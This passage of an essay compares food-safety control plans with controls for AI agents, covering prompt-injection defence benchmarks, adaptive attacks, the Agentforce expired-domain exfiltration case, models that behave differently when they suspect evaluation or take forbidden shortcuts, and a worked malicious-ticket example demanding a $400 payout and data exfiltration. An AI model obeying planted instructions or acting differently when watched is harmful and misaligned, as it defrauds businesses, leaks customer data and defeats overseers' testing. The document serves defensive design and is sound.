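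It is harder to escape their conclusion that no experiment can prove a defence of this kind is robust. The best a team can do, they argue, is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A shop that validates a filter therefore learns only how it held up against the strongest attack the shop has thought of so far, whereas a food company that validates an oven gets a number it can still rely on next year.

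### A filter that scored zero

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple controls at the boundary between an agent and its tools. A "Minimizer" edits each request the agent sends to a tool, removing private details the tool doesn't need. A "Sanitizer" rewrites what the tools return. Both are language models with a short prompt, so a developer can add them to an existing agent without retraining anything.

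On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time with no defence, 18.2% with the Minimizer and never with the Sanitizer. Without attacks, the Sanitizer reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.0% to 74.1%. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer did not improve security and reduced that share further, to 58.4%, because the Minimizer sometimes removed details that the task required.

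AgentDojo has 949 security tests, so by the sampling rule, no successful attacks would exclude a success rate above about 0.3%. The researchers then tested the Sanitizer harder on the benchmark's Slack tasks. They began with the standard attacks. When those failed, they tried injections disguised as routine data, and when those failed too, they let a language model that knew about the defence refine the text over ten rounds. They tested PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections, in the same way.

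| Defence | Standard attacks | Added by disguised attacks | Added by adaptive attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The Sanitizer's failure rate rose from zero to 30%, roughly a hundred times the limit that the sampling rule appeared to set. The limit was calculated correctly, but all 949 tests used the same style of attack, and the new attacks used a different one.

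Bhagwatkar and colleagues regard 30% as strong robustness because the attacker needed much more effort. That is fair compared with PromptArmor, but it would not reassure a shop with valuable order records. An attacker with more than ten rounds might also do better.

The study also found that benchmarks can make an agent look less secure than it is. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, but it also forces those tools into the agent's toolset. When the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate of attacks on an unprotected agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Any defence tested on the original version would therefore have looked better or worse for reasons that had little to do with injection.

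AgentDojo had errors too. Some of its injections overwrote information that the task required, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent was bound to fail even if it ignored the attack. One check for a message to a colleague failed the agent if the inbox had two new messages instead of exactly one. With these problems fixed, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of its tasks under one type of attack, up from 60.9%. Before relying on a benchmark, a builder should read a sample of its failures by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did with their successful attacks.

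### What a test report should include

Later work mostly supports the case for adaptive testing. In a 2026 competition that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. At least some attempts succeeded against each model. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 suggest that models have improved a great deal since the 2025 studies, but this has not made fixed test sets more informative.

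A useful result has to include the number of attempts. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, argues that testing with a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only to those attacks, and reports how the success rate grows as the attacker gets more tries. The increase can be large, as it was for Opus 4.6 in the screen test. If the shop closes an account after three suspicious tickets, the success rate after a few attempts is more relevant to it, provided the thief can't easily open more accounts.

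Testers should also state what the attacker knew. *PIPETTE (2026)*, a study of how to make agents more robust, points out that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know how the defence works and for attackers who refine their text through repeated tries. The shop can hinder the second kind by limiting tickets and keeping its replies uninformative. These measures do little against someone who has studied their own copy of the filter and needs only one ticket.

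An automated attacker gets better at beating the models it trains on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, planted injections in 85 recorded agent tasks. It warns that comparisons between models need caution because Shade trained against Claude models. A low success rate against another model might mean that the model is robust, or that Shade trained less against it.

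Finally, a comparison is much easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents such a method, based on a study of 14 models, which combines adaptive attacks with isolating individual variables. If the shop changed its model, its filter and its list of tools in the same week and then saw fewer successful test injections, it wouldn't know which change had helped and might later undo that one.

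### Models that suspect a test

Unlike bacteria in a challenge study, a language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a recent model often suspects it is being evaluated. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

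A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not harm the test if the model behaves the same way regardless. Evidence on whether models do so is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose raised or lowered the success rate substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

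*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a stronger effect in a small experiment on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which is closely related to Mythos 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Its result may also be closer to OpenAI's than it first appears, because the line hints at the test's purpose.

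In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

None of these studies measured resistance to planted instructions, so it is too early to assume that injection tests badly overstate or understate it. But a shop can take some easy precautions. It can send its test injections through the real checkout form, mix them with ordinary tickets on a normal working day, and use believable names and addresses instead of "Test Test" at "1 Example Street".

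The problem is also limited to controls that depend on the model's behaviour. A gate that compares a refund with the payment record runs the same code in a test as in normal use.

### The five-dollar domain

That is one of several reasons structural controls are easier to validate. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was an action gate or a quarantined reader. Rewording a ticket can't get a refund of $50.01 past a $50 ceiling. To test the ceiling, the shop can request refunds of $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01, then look for other ways the agent could give away money, such as store credit.

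Researchers have begun to test these defences against adaptive attackers too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift towards enforcing security outside the model instead of training the model to refuse malicious instructions. An attacker who can't get past such a control with persuasive text will look for something its designers took for granted.

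In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents that work with a company's customer records. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an outsider could plant instructions in the description field of an ordinary web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent then followed the planted instructions as well and sent customer data to an outside server.

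Salesforce had a list of approved web domains, a sensible structural control, but one domain on the list had expired and anyone could register it. The researchers bought it for about five dollars, and the stolen data then went to an approved address.

The list worked as Salesforce had set it up. Tests would have passed whether they checked that the agent contacted only approved domains or injected instructions to send data to unapproved ones. The problem arose outside the software, when the domain's registration lapsed. Whoever approved the domain presumably had good reason to trust its owner, but that reason no longer applied.

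The O'Reilly article uses the case to argue that companies should focus less on filtering inputs and more on checking each action against fixed rules, including lists of approved destinations. This is generally good advice, but the control that failed here was an approved list. The facts a fixed rule depends on also need checking, because the rule is unreliable if they are wrong.

Company A, the Swedish feed producer, had a similar problem when it switched to dirtier soymeal. For an agent, the change often happens at another company. The model's developer may release a new version, a tool's supplier may add a field that strangers can write in, or a business partner may let a domain lapse.

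The shop can address some of this by recording, next to each control, the facts it relies on and who will check them. For a list of approved domains, the check could be a program that looks up each registration daily and removes any domain that has expired or changed owners. For the filter, it could be a rule that the team must repeat its attacks before a new model or a new source of text goes live. The rule has to cover changes that look like improvements, because a safer model may read and summarise a document that the old one would have refused to open.

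## How control plans became paperwork

The sixth premise was that organisations keep doing what their plans say. If the program that runs a daily check on approved domains crashes in March and no one notices until June, the check protects nobody during those months. Food companies have had control plans for decades, and some have failed badly at following them.

### The butcher's plan

*E. coli* O157 is a gut bacterium that cattle carry without harm but that can destroy a person's kidneys. *E. coli O157 outbreaks in the United Kingdom* (Pennington, 2014) describes an outbreak in late 1996, caused by cooked meat from a butcher in Wishaw, Scotland, in which there were 503 cases and 17 people died directly of the infection. Hugh Pennington, a microbiologist, chaired the government's expert group on the outbreak. The group recommended that every food business adopt HACCP and that, in the meantime,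 butchers who sold both raw and unwrapped cooked meat need a licence. Councils received £19 million to speed up HACCP adoption, and licensing reached Wales in 2001.

William Tudor had a licence and a HACCP plan. His firm, John Tudor and Son, supplied cold cooked meat for school meals in four council areas of South Wales. In September 2005, children began arriving at a hospital in Merthyr Tydfil with bloody diarrhoea. The outbreak grew to 157 cases, 118 of them confirmed, and affected 44 schools. Thirty-one people went to hospital, eight of them with a complication that causes kidney failure. Mason Jones, who was five and had just started school, died.

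Investigators found closely matching bacteria in patients, in leftover cooked meat from five schools, in a raw joint at Tudor's premises and in droppings from the farm the meat came from. The bacteria probably spread from raw to cooked meat on a vacuum-packing machine that staff used for both. A court later heard that this machine was the source, as BBC News reported in *Vacuum packer 'was E.coli source'*. Schools serve sliced ham without cooking it again, so any bacteria the machine left on the meat reached the children alive.

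Pennington also chaired the public inquiry, which reported in 2009. It found that Tudor's plan was not valid and was in places "positively inaccurate and misleading", according to The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak*. The plan gave physically impossible cooling rates for some products and left out the processing of cooked meat bought from other companies, a major part of the business. Most of the staff had never seen the plan or didn't know what HACCP meant. They usually cleaned the machinery with a product for washing lorries, and the wipes for the temperature probe had expired in 1991.

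A council officer noticed that using a single vacuum packer for raw and cooked meat broke Tudor's own plan, according to *Officer defends butcher decision*, a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. Another officer visited five times in 2005. She accepted the manager's explanation of how staff would clean the machine between raw and cooked meat, and told the inquiry that the business had not posed "an imminent risk", the food safety blog barfblog reported. The Food Standards Agency's *FSA Local Authority Letter (EN/E/09/026), 22 May 2009* noted that no specific rule prohibited using one machine for both.

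The temperature records looked complete because somebody had written them in batches. A forensic scientist found that one person had used one ink for every entry from 28 July 2004 to 2 February 2005. Council officers had inspected the premises on both dates. They had also asked for the records in January, when Tudor said they had been "taken home for updating". An officer had become suspicious in April 2001 because so many of the records were in the same style of writing and colour of pen. She noted this, but her successors didn't follow it up. The council issued Tudor a licence six weeks before the outbreak began.

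One view of the case is that Tudor was a criminal and no system would have stopped him. He often told staff to put spoiled meat into faggots, a kind of meatball, to hide the smell. In 2007 he pleaded guilty to seven food offences, and the court sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The inquiry put the responsibility squarely on him.

But an inspector could have found the impossible cooling rate by reading the plan, without catching anybody in a lie. Pennington accepts that Tudor's dishonesty made the inspectors' job difficult, but says they missed fundamental flaws in the plan. Food Manufacture's *Food inspection failures allowed Wales E.coli outbreak* (2009) reports that concerns got lost between visits. According to barfblog's *E.coli butcher*, the officer responsible for advising on the plan had been in the job for only a few months and had never dealt with a business of this kind.

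Licensing and HACCP seem to have made some difference at butchers' shops. By Pennington's count, England and Wales had 15 outbreaks linked to butchers from 1997 to 2000, three in 2001, and one from 2002 to 2004. England introduced licensing in 2000 and Wales in 2001. The numbers are small and there is no comparison group, but they are consistent with most butchers taking the scheme seriously. But the butcher who caused the 2005 outbreak had the same licence as all the others.

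### Superior ratings

Large food buyers often require their suppliers to pass an audit by a private company, and the supplier usually pays for it. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) describes several outbreaks at places that had recently passed an audit.

The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut butter and other peanut ingredients to hundreds of companies. On 27 March 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated the safety of its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The company knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. By January 2009, the company's products were at the centre of an outbreak that made 691 people ill and killed nine. Federal investigators then found that the company's own tests had detected *Salmonella* as early as June 2007.

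The Peanut Corporation selected AIB, paid it and received its reports, according to *Letter to FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg* (2012), signed by senior Democrats on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The audit was a standard one and cost about $1,000, according to Food Engineering's *Congressional hearings put food processors in the hot seat* (2009). Kellogg, one of the buyers, received the audit reports for 2007 and 2008, according to the trade blog Perishable Pundit. Nestlé sent its own auditors to the Peanut Corporation, who found filth and pests, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Nestlé's auditors came at other times and may have looked at other things, so the comparison isn't a clean test of whether it matters who pays the auditor, but it does suggest that a careful visitor could see the problems.

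Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, is a different case because its owners seem to have wanted advice. Primus Labs audited the farm through a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety. In August 2010 the farm scored 95%, which also counted as "superior". The owners asked how to make their operation safer, and the auditor suggested replacing the machine that cooled the melons, because it reused its water. Partly on that advice, they bought second-hand equipment that had previously processed potatoes. They had added chlorine to the old system's water but added none to the new system's.

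On 25 July 2011, a second auditor gave the farm 96%. Within weeks its melons were causing one of the deadliest foodborne illness outbreaks in American history. *Listeria* infected 147 people and killed 33, according to a later count in *Science Sidelined* (Bailin, 2013). FDA tested 39 samples from the farm in September and found *Listeria* in 13. The agency told the committee that the new equipment and the untreated water were two probable causes, according to *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (CIDRAP, 2012).

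Food Engineering points out that the auditor recorded the untreated water on the front page of his report. But the audit deducted points only for breaking FDA regulations, and FDA had issued only guidance for melons. "Guidelines are opinions", the head of Bio Food Safety told the committee. The final certificate gave the score but listed none of the deficiencies. The farm's distributor told the committee that it mainly looked at the score.

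The House letter gives other reasons to doubt the score. Jensen Farms chose its auditor from a list of approved auditors supplied by large buyers, and an auditor known for failing farms might have got less work. The farm had at least two weeks' notice of the 2011 visit, and someone from the distributor came beforehand to make sure everything was in order. The auditor stayed four hours. Primus Labs passed more than 97% of the sites it audited and had never reported a finding to a public authority.

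In *A misunderstanding of third-party audits*, Art Davis defends the auditors by arguing that nobody intended such audits to uncover dishonesty or fraud by a supplier's senior managers. This is a reasonable defence of the Peanut Corporation's auditor, who could see only what the company chose to show, but it doesn't work for Jensen Farms' auditor, because the farm hid nothing and followed the auditor's advice.

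Inspectors with no financial interest in the result may not do much better. Powell and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and other restaurants. One explanation is that a single serious fault may be enough to cause an outbreak, while an inspection score adds together many small faults.

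### Five ways to end up with paper

The remedy for a useless plan depends on how it became useless.

A control plan most easily becomes paperwork when a company writes it without studying its own business. Mortimore and Wallace (2013) say in their textbook *HACCP* that many companies believe they have a working system because they have a written plan, although the contents are often poor. These companies spend their time writing and updating documents when they should be thinking about hazards. A template makes this easier because the resulting plan looks finished. A number like Tudor's cooling rate can stay in a plan if nobody checks it with a thermometer, although Pennington doesn't say where Tudor's rate came from.

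Other people study the business but don't know enough to recognise its hazards. John Barr, the Wishaw butcher, kept a visibly clean shop, and his customers had recently voted him Scottish butcher of the year. His staff wiped the work surfaces with a washing-up liquid labelled "biodegradable", which his senior staff took to mean that it killed bacteria. Pennington's laboratory found that *E. coli* could grow in it. The judge who investigated the deaths blamed ignorance and criticised the council's inspectors for failing to identify the hazards in the shop.

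Training requirements, which are supposed to prevent this, can also turn into paperwork. When licensing began in Wales, an inspector thought that Tudor should have completed an intermediate course in food handling. He and other butchers hadn't, and Bridgend Council had them sit a 26-question exam with a pass mark of 50% instead.

A company can also treat a critical step as ordinary housekeeping, as in the plants that Bryan criticised and at Boar's Head. At Tudor's, cleaning the vacuum packer was the only safeguard against raw meat contaminating school lunches, yet nobody monitored it as a critical control point. Similarly, the wash water at Jensen Farms was probably the step that mattered most, but it carried no marks. Both steps went uncontrolled, though there is no evidence that anyone at either firm deliberately reclassified a step to avoid monitoring it.

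Some firms keep records to satisfy the inspector. Tudor's were fraudulent, but honest firms can develop a milder form of the same habit. *Risk Regulation and Compliance* (Hutter and Amodu, 2008), written for the Pennington inquiry, cites research finding that small food firms took compliance to mean doing whatever an inspector had told them to do on the last visit, and that the law itself had little relevance to them. An owner who thinks this way has no reason to look at the temperature log between visits.

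Finally, some firms can't manage the work. Hutter and Amodu explain that British food law relies on "enforced self-regulation", in which the government sets broad standards and each business works out how to meet them. This suits large, well-informed companies that can hire specialists, but a café owner may lack both the money and the technical knowledge to work out what the law requires.

Burden does not explain South Wales well, however. Barr had about 40 employees, and Tudor had large public contracts. A simpler plan would not have changed the culture at Tudor's premises either. Chris Griffith, a food safety professor, told the inquiry that the culture was "dominated by saving money", according to barfblog's *Groundhog Day*.

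### Simpler plans and safety culture

Small firms that do want to comply are usually offered guidance with some of the thinking already done. The Food Standards Agency's *Safe catering* takes caterers through HACCP in seven plain-language steps. The agency also produces Safer Food Better Business, a ready-made pack for restaurants, cafés and takeaways.

A ready-made pack can be too general to follow. Islington Council (2024) offers local businesses an adapted version with room for clearer standards, such as exactly where to keep raw meat, when to check temperatures, and how long cooked food may take to cool. The council expects this to make the pack easier to follow, which is plausible, because a cook told to get food "in the fridge within 90 minutes" doesn't have to decide what "cool food quickly" means. A good simplified plan therefore leaves out the analysis a small firm can't do but keeps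 the numbers its staff need.

There is little evidence on whether such packs reduce illness. Slides from East Midlands Councils (2024) describe a Cardiff Metropolitan University study of 299 hygiene inspection reports from 2013 to 2016. Cross-contamination, which includes failing to keep raw and cooked food apart, was the most common hygiene failure, at 24%, compared with 16% for poor temperature control. Tudor's main fault was therefore still common about a decade later, although the figures can't show whether simplified plans had made it less common.

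The other common answer is safety culture, which roughly means what staff do about safety when nobody is checking. Powell and colleagues argue that companies with a strong culture are likely to use an audit to improve their practices, while others may get one only because a customer demands it. This is probably true, but a bad culture is much easier to identify after an outbreak than before one. The Cardiff researchers gave a questionnaire to 45 managers of small food businesses, but managers know which answers are expected.

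Pennington draws the more practical lesson that inspectors need experience and even intuition, as well as a checklist, to catch somebody like Tudor. The officer who wondered about the pens in 2001 had that intuition, but the next officer didn't act on her suspicion. The Food Standards Agency's later review, *Food and feed law enforcement in Wales*, found that Welsh councils had embedded the inquiry's recommendations in their procedures.

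### Records that software writes

People should falsify records by hand much less often with agents. The online shop's harness can write a log entry each time the gate checks a refund, so no employee has to fill in the entries at the end of the week. If the log is a signed chain, as in Aegis, later changes to it will be detectable.

However, this works only for records that the gate makes. Suppose the agent closes a ticket with the words "I confirmed that the order exists and that the customer has not already had a refund." The model generated that sentence, and it may be false. Accepting it as a record of a check would repeat the mistake of accepting Tudor's temperature log, because both are reports by the party that did the work. The shop should count a check as done only if the software that performs the check has recorded it.

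A genuine log can also go unread. Somebody had to write Tudor's records by hand, whereas a harness can produce a million correct entries that no person ever opens. An inspector could tell from the ink that the butcher's log was suspicious, but the entries in a genuine log don't show whether anyone reads them. The shop could record who opened each alert and what they did about it, although people can click through that step without reading the alert.

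Copied plans may become more of a problem with agents than they were with food, because a language model can write a 20-page hazard analysis of a customer-support agent in a minute. The analysis would probably describe a typical shop quite well, but it might leave out this shop's delivery-note field, just as Tudor's plan left out the meat he bought from other companies. To check the plan, a manager could choose a few of its rules at random and ask the developers to show where the harness enforces each one. It would be just as useful to choose a few real tickets and check that the plan covers every source of text the agent read.

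Lack of knowledge is a problem for agents too, particularly in small shops. A shop with three employees will probably buy its agent from a software company, and may not know which database fields strangers can write to. The software company can help by switching on sensible limits by default, as Safer Food Better Business gives a café a plan to start from. But only the shop knows that its staff paste customers' emails into a field marked "internal notes".

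Software buyers also rely on certificates, which have some of the same weaknesses as the melon farm's 96%. The retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, according to Gregg Steinhafel, its chief executive at the time. Around two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its tills. The assessor may not have been careless, since a company can meet a standard and still have a weakness that the standard doesn't cover. But a shop that buys an agent because of its security certificate should read the report behind the certificate, including the list of deficiencies, and find out whether the assessor looked at untrusted inputs.

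### Approving 97% of requests

The best evidence that a control on agents can become a formality concerns human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

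A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% are safe, a careful user would approve 97%. Likewise, Primus Labs' pass rate would have been fine if nearly all the farms it audited had been safe. Finding out whether users are paying attention requires planting a bad request and checking whether they approve it.

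Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, researchers replaced a routine request with one for a dangerous command. They gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. Hyrax, a software company, reports the results on its blog. The last column converts them to the log reductions used in food safety.

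| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Share | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 0.06 logs |
| Auto mode classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% | 0.96 logs |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own computers. The classifier was tested on a fixed set of commands, and an adaptive attack would probably get more past it. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let more than half through.

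People seem to read more carefully when they are asked bigger questions less often. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans, according to Hyrax. Many of the rejections are probably about how to write the program rather than safety, but either kind of objection requires reading the plan.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people get used to Claude Code, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. That may work for programming, where a user can often restore an earlier version of a file, but it is less suitable for an agent that sends email, because nobody can take back a sent message.

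At the shop, a rule such as "an employee approves every refund" could therefore fail within a day, even though the log would show a name and a time beside each approval. The shop should instead let the gate handle small refunds that match an order and a returned item, and send the employee only the few that don't. It can then occasionally plant a false request among those and count how many the employee catches. If the employee approves two planted requests in a row, the shop should treat this as a breach of a critical limit, stop relying on the approvals, and recheck the refunds that went through since the employee last caught a planted request.

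## A control-point plan for a customer-support agent

The plan below is an invented example for the online shop's support agent. It is short so that staff are more likely to follow it. No company has tried it, and a real shop would need to replace the numbers with its own. The example shop gets 200 tickets a day and employs a support manager, a few support staff, a developer and a part-time accountant.

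### From ticket to refund

1. A logged-in customer submits a ticket. The harness saves an exact copy with the account number.
2. A quarantined reader turns the ticket into a form with an order number, one of eight complaint types, and whether the customer wants a refund. If the type is "injury" or "other", an employee takes over.
3. The harness fetches the order, provided that it belongs to that account. It leaves out the delivery note and all other free text.
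4. If the complaint could be a known fault, the harness searches the web for the product's model number. A second reader, which has no customer data, reads each page and returns "fault reported", "no fault reported" or "unclear".
5. The main model receives the form, the order and the search answer. It can request a refund, write an email or pass the ticket to an employee.
6. A refund gate checks any refund request. An approved refund waits for an hour, then the gate checks it again and the payment service pays it.
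7. An outbound gate checks every email and web search before it leaves.
8. The harness files the record and clears the model's context, so the agent carries nothing from one ticket to the next.

The plan assumes some prerequisites:

- **Least privilege.** The harness's database account can open one order at a time and can't search the rest.
- **Isolated credentials.** The harness holds the keys to the payment and email systems, no model ever receives them, and they expire within an hour.
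- **Protected controls.** The agent has no permission to edit the gates, their rules or the logs.
- **A named person on duty** who can stop the agent at once.
- **Ordinary upkeep**, such as software updates and strong staff passwords.

Several of these measures also appear in the interim advice on agents that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the advice recommends short-lived credentials, named responsibility and the ability to halt an agent immediately.

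### Three hazards and three control points

The critical control points are the readers, the refund gate and the outbound gate. The readers are critical because the main model writes its own emails. If a web page's text reached that model, the model might copy a link to a fake refund form into an email, and the customer might type in their card details. The outbound gate would check the address on that email but couldn't evaluate the wording.

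| | Ticket that instructs the agent to pay a refund | Web page that tries to extract customer data | Out-of-date order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control point** | Refund gate | Web reader and outbound gate | Refund gate, at the moment of payment |
| **Critical limit** | The order belongs to the account. Total refunds never exceed the price paid. Above $25 the warehouse must have scanned the returned item, and above $50 an employee decides. | No value outside the three permitted answers reaches the main model. Emails go only to the address on the order. Searches contain only a model number from the shop's catalogue. | The payment service confirmed the refundable balance less than 10 seconds before the money moves. |
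| **Monitoring** | The gate checks every request. | The harness checks every answer, and the gate every email and search. | The gate times every confirmation. |
| **Corrective action** | Refuse, and have an employee read the ticket. If a refund breaks the limit, stop automatic refunds and review all those since the last passed test. | Block the item, switch off web search and keep a copy of the page. If anything got out, review all emails and searches since the last passed test. | Don't pay. Correct the order record, and check other tickets that the agent answered from old data. |
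| **Verification** | Each week the developer submits test tickets, including one for a cent too much. The accountant matches refunds to payments. | Each week the developer plants an instruction on a test page and tries to send an email to an outside address. | Each week an employee refunds a test order by hand, then has the agent try to refund it again. |
| **Record** | Request, rule applied, decision | Page, answer, recipient or search terms | Order record and payment balance, with times |

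Before launch, the team would also have to validate each control by attacking it. The accountant should choose some of the tests because the developer wrote the rules.

### A malicious ticket

Suppose a thief buys a $22 kettle and submits a ticket saying that the lid is cracked. Below the complaint, the thief adds a notice telling the support system that the manager has approved a $400 goodwill payment. The thief instructs the system to pay it now and to email last month's orders to an outside address.

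The harness saves the ticket and passes it to the reader. The notice may mislead the reader, but the reader's form has no field for an amount or an email address. If the reader enters "goodwill payment" as the complaint type, the harness rejects the value and sends the ticket to an employee. Otherwise, the reader records that the kettle arrived damaged and the customer wants a refund. The main model requests a $22 refund. The gate confirms that the order is genuine and has not already been refunded, and the shop pays an hour later.

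The thief therefore gets $22, the same as from an ordinary lie, instead of $400 and a list of customers.

Suppose that a developer's mistake has let the full text of tickets through to the main model. The model requests a $400 refund, and the gate refuses because the customer paid only $22. That amount could not have come from the form, so the person on duty stops the agent. The developer looks for the leak, and the manager reviews the refunds and emails since the last passed test. David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. The shop should investigate the first refusal of this kind.

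### A stale record

The shop's order database copies refunds from the payment service only once a night, so it can be wrong for most of a day.

- **9:50.** An honest customer reports a cracked $22 kettle. The gate confirms with the payment service that nobody has refunded the order, and puts the refund in the one-hour queue.
- **10:05.** The customer gets impatient and phones. The employee who answers looks at the order database, finds no refund, and issues one by hand.
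- **10:50.** The agent's refund reaches the front of the queue. The order database still shows no refund, but the gate queries the payment service again and finds that nothing is left to refund. It cancels the payment.
- **10:51.** The harness corrects the order record, and the agent emails the customer to say that the shop made the refund at 10:05.

If the gate had relied on its 9:50 check, the hold, which is meant to give employees time to catch mistakes, would have caused the shop to pay twice. The shop should also set the payment service to reject any refund above the remaining balance, because two requests in the same second could both pass the gate. To fix the cause, the developer could show queued refunds on the screen that phone staff use.

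### A convincing lie

The plan doesn't catch a customer who falsely writes that the kettle's lid arrived cracked and that boiling water ran across the counter. The ticket is polite and detailed, and it contains no instructions. The reader correctly reports that the customer says the kettle arrived damaged. The order is genuine and hasn't been refunded before, and the price is under $25. The shop therefore pays the refund, even though every limit is met and the log is accurate.

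An employee who read the ticket might not do any better, because it contains nothing they could check. The shop could ask for the kettle back, but then it would pay postage on honest claims. Suppose a prepaid label costs $8 and asking for returns would deter every liar. If a share *f* of claims is false, the shop loses 22*f* dollars per claim without returns and 8(1 − *f*) with them. These losses are equal when *f* = 8/30, so asking for returns is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of claims are false.

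The plan doesn't measure *f*, so someone has to estimate it. The manager could ask customers to return the item in a random one in 20 of the cheap claims, and count how many then drop their claim. This would overstate dishonesty somewhat, since some honest customers won't bother to post a broken kettle.

People also have to interpret patterns and decide when to make exceptions. Software can flag that six customers at one address have claimed for cracked lids, but an employee has to work out whether they are colluding, live in the same student residence or had their parcels damaged by a careless courier. Similarly, a regular customer whose $60 toaster failed a day after the returns period ended may deserve a refund that the gates would block.

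### What the plan costs

Of the plan's drawbacks, refused tasks have the best published figures. With Jacob and colleagues' fixed-form reader, two of their agents completed as many tasks as before, and another completed about a third fewer. If the shop's agent could finish 150 of the 200 daily tickets without the plan, losses in that range would send 0 to 51 of those tickets to employees. The losses with CaMeL on professional tasks, 13 to 22 percentage points, would send 27 to 43. Most complaints about kettles fit on a form, so 20 a day seems a reasonable guess.

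Such restrictions may limit customer-support agents less than many other agents. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. The Record notes that the person who proposed the idea admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". But a customer is already entitled to ask for a refund and to have information about their own order, so a support agent can do much of its job with a customer's privileges.

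There seem to be no published figures for the staff time a plan like this takes. The estimates below assume five minutes for each ticket or refused call an employee handles, and a five-day week.

| Work | Basis | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets that don't fit the form | 20 tickets (range 0 to 51) | 100 (0 to 255) |
| Calls that the gates wrongly refuse | 1.2–1.5% of 300 calls, the rates for Aegis and PlanGuard | 20 |
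| Refunds above $50 | 10 refunds at two minutes each | 20 |
| Tests and log reviews | Three hours a week | 36 |
| **Total** | | **176 (76 to 331)** |

An agent that finished 150 tickets a day would save 750 minutes. The plan would use about 23% of that saving (range 10% to 44%), not counting the work of writing the software. The first row accounts for most of the high estimate, so the shop should try fitting a few hundred old tickets onto the form before building anything.

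The number of attacks should make little difference to these costs. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the security company Check Point was detecting indirect injection in nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. At that rate, the shop would see about two such tickets a day, though the figure may include false alarms. The reader processes every ticket the same way, so most malicious ones would need no extra attention from employees.

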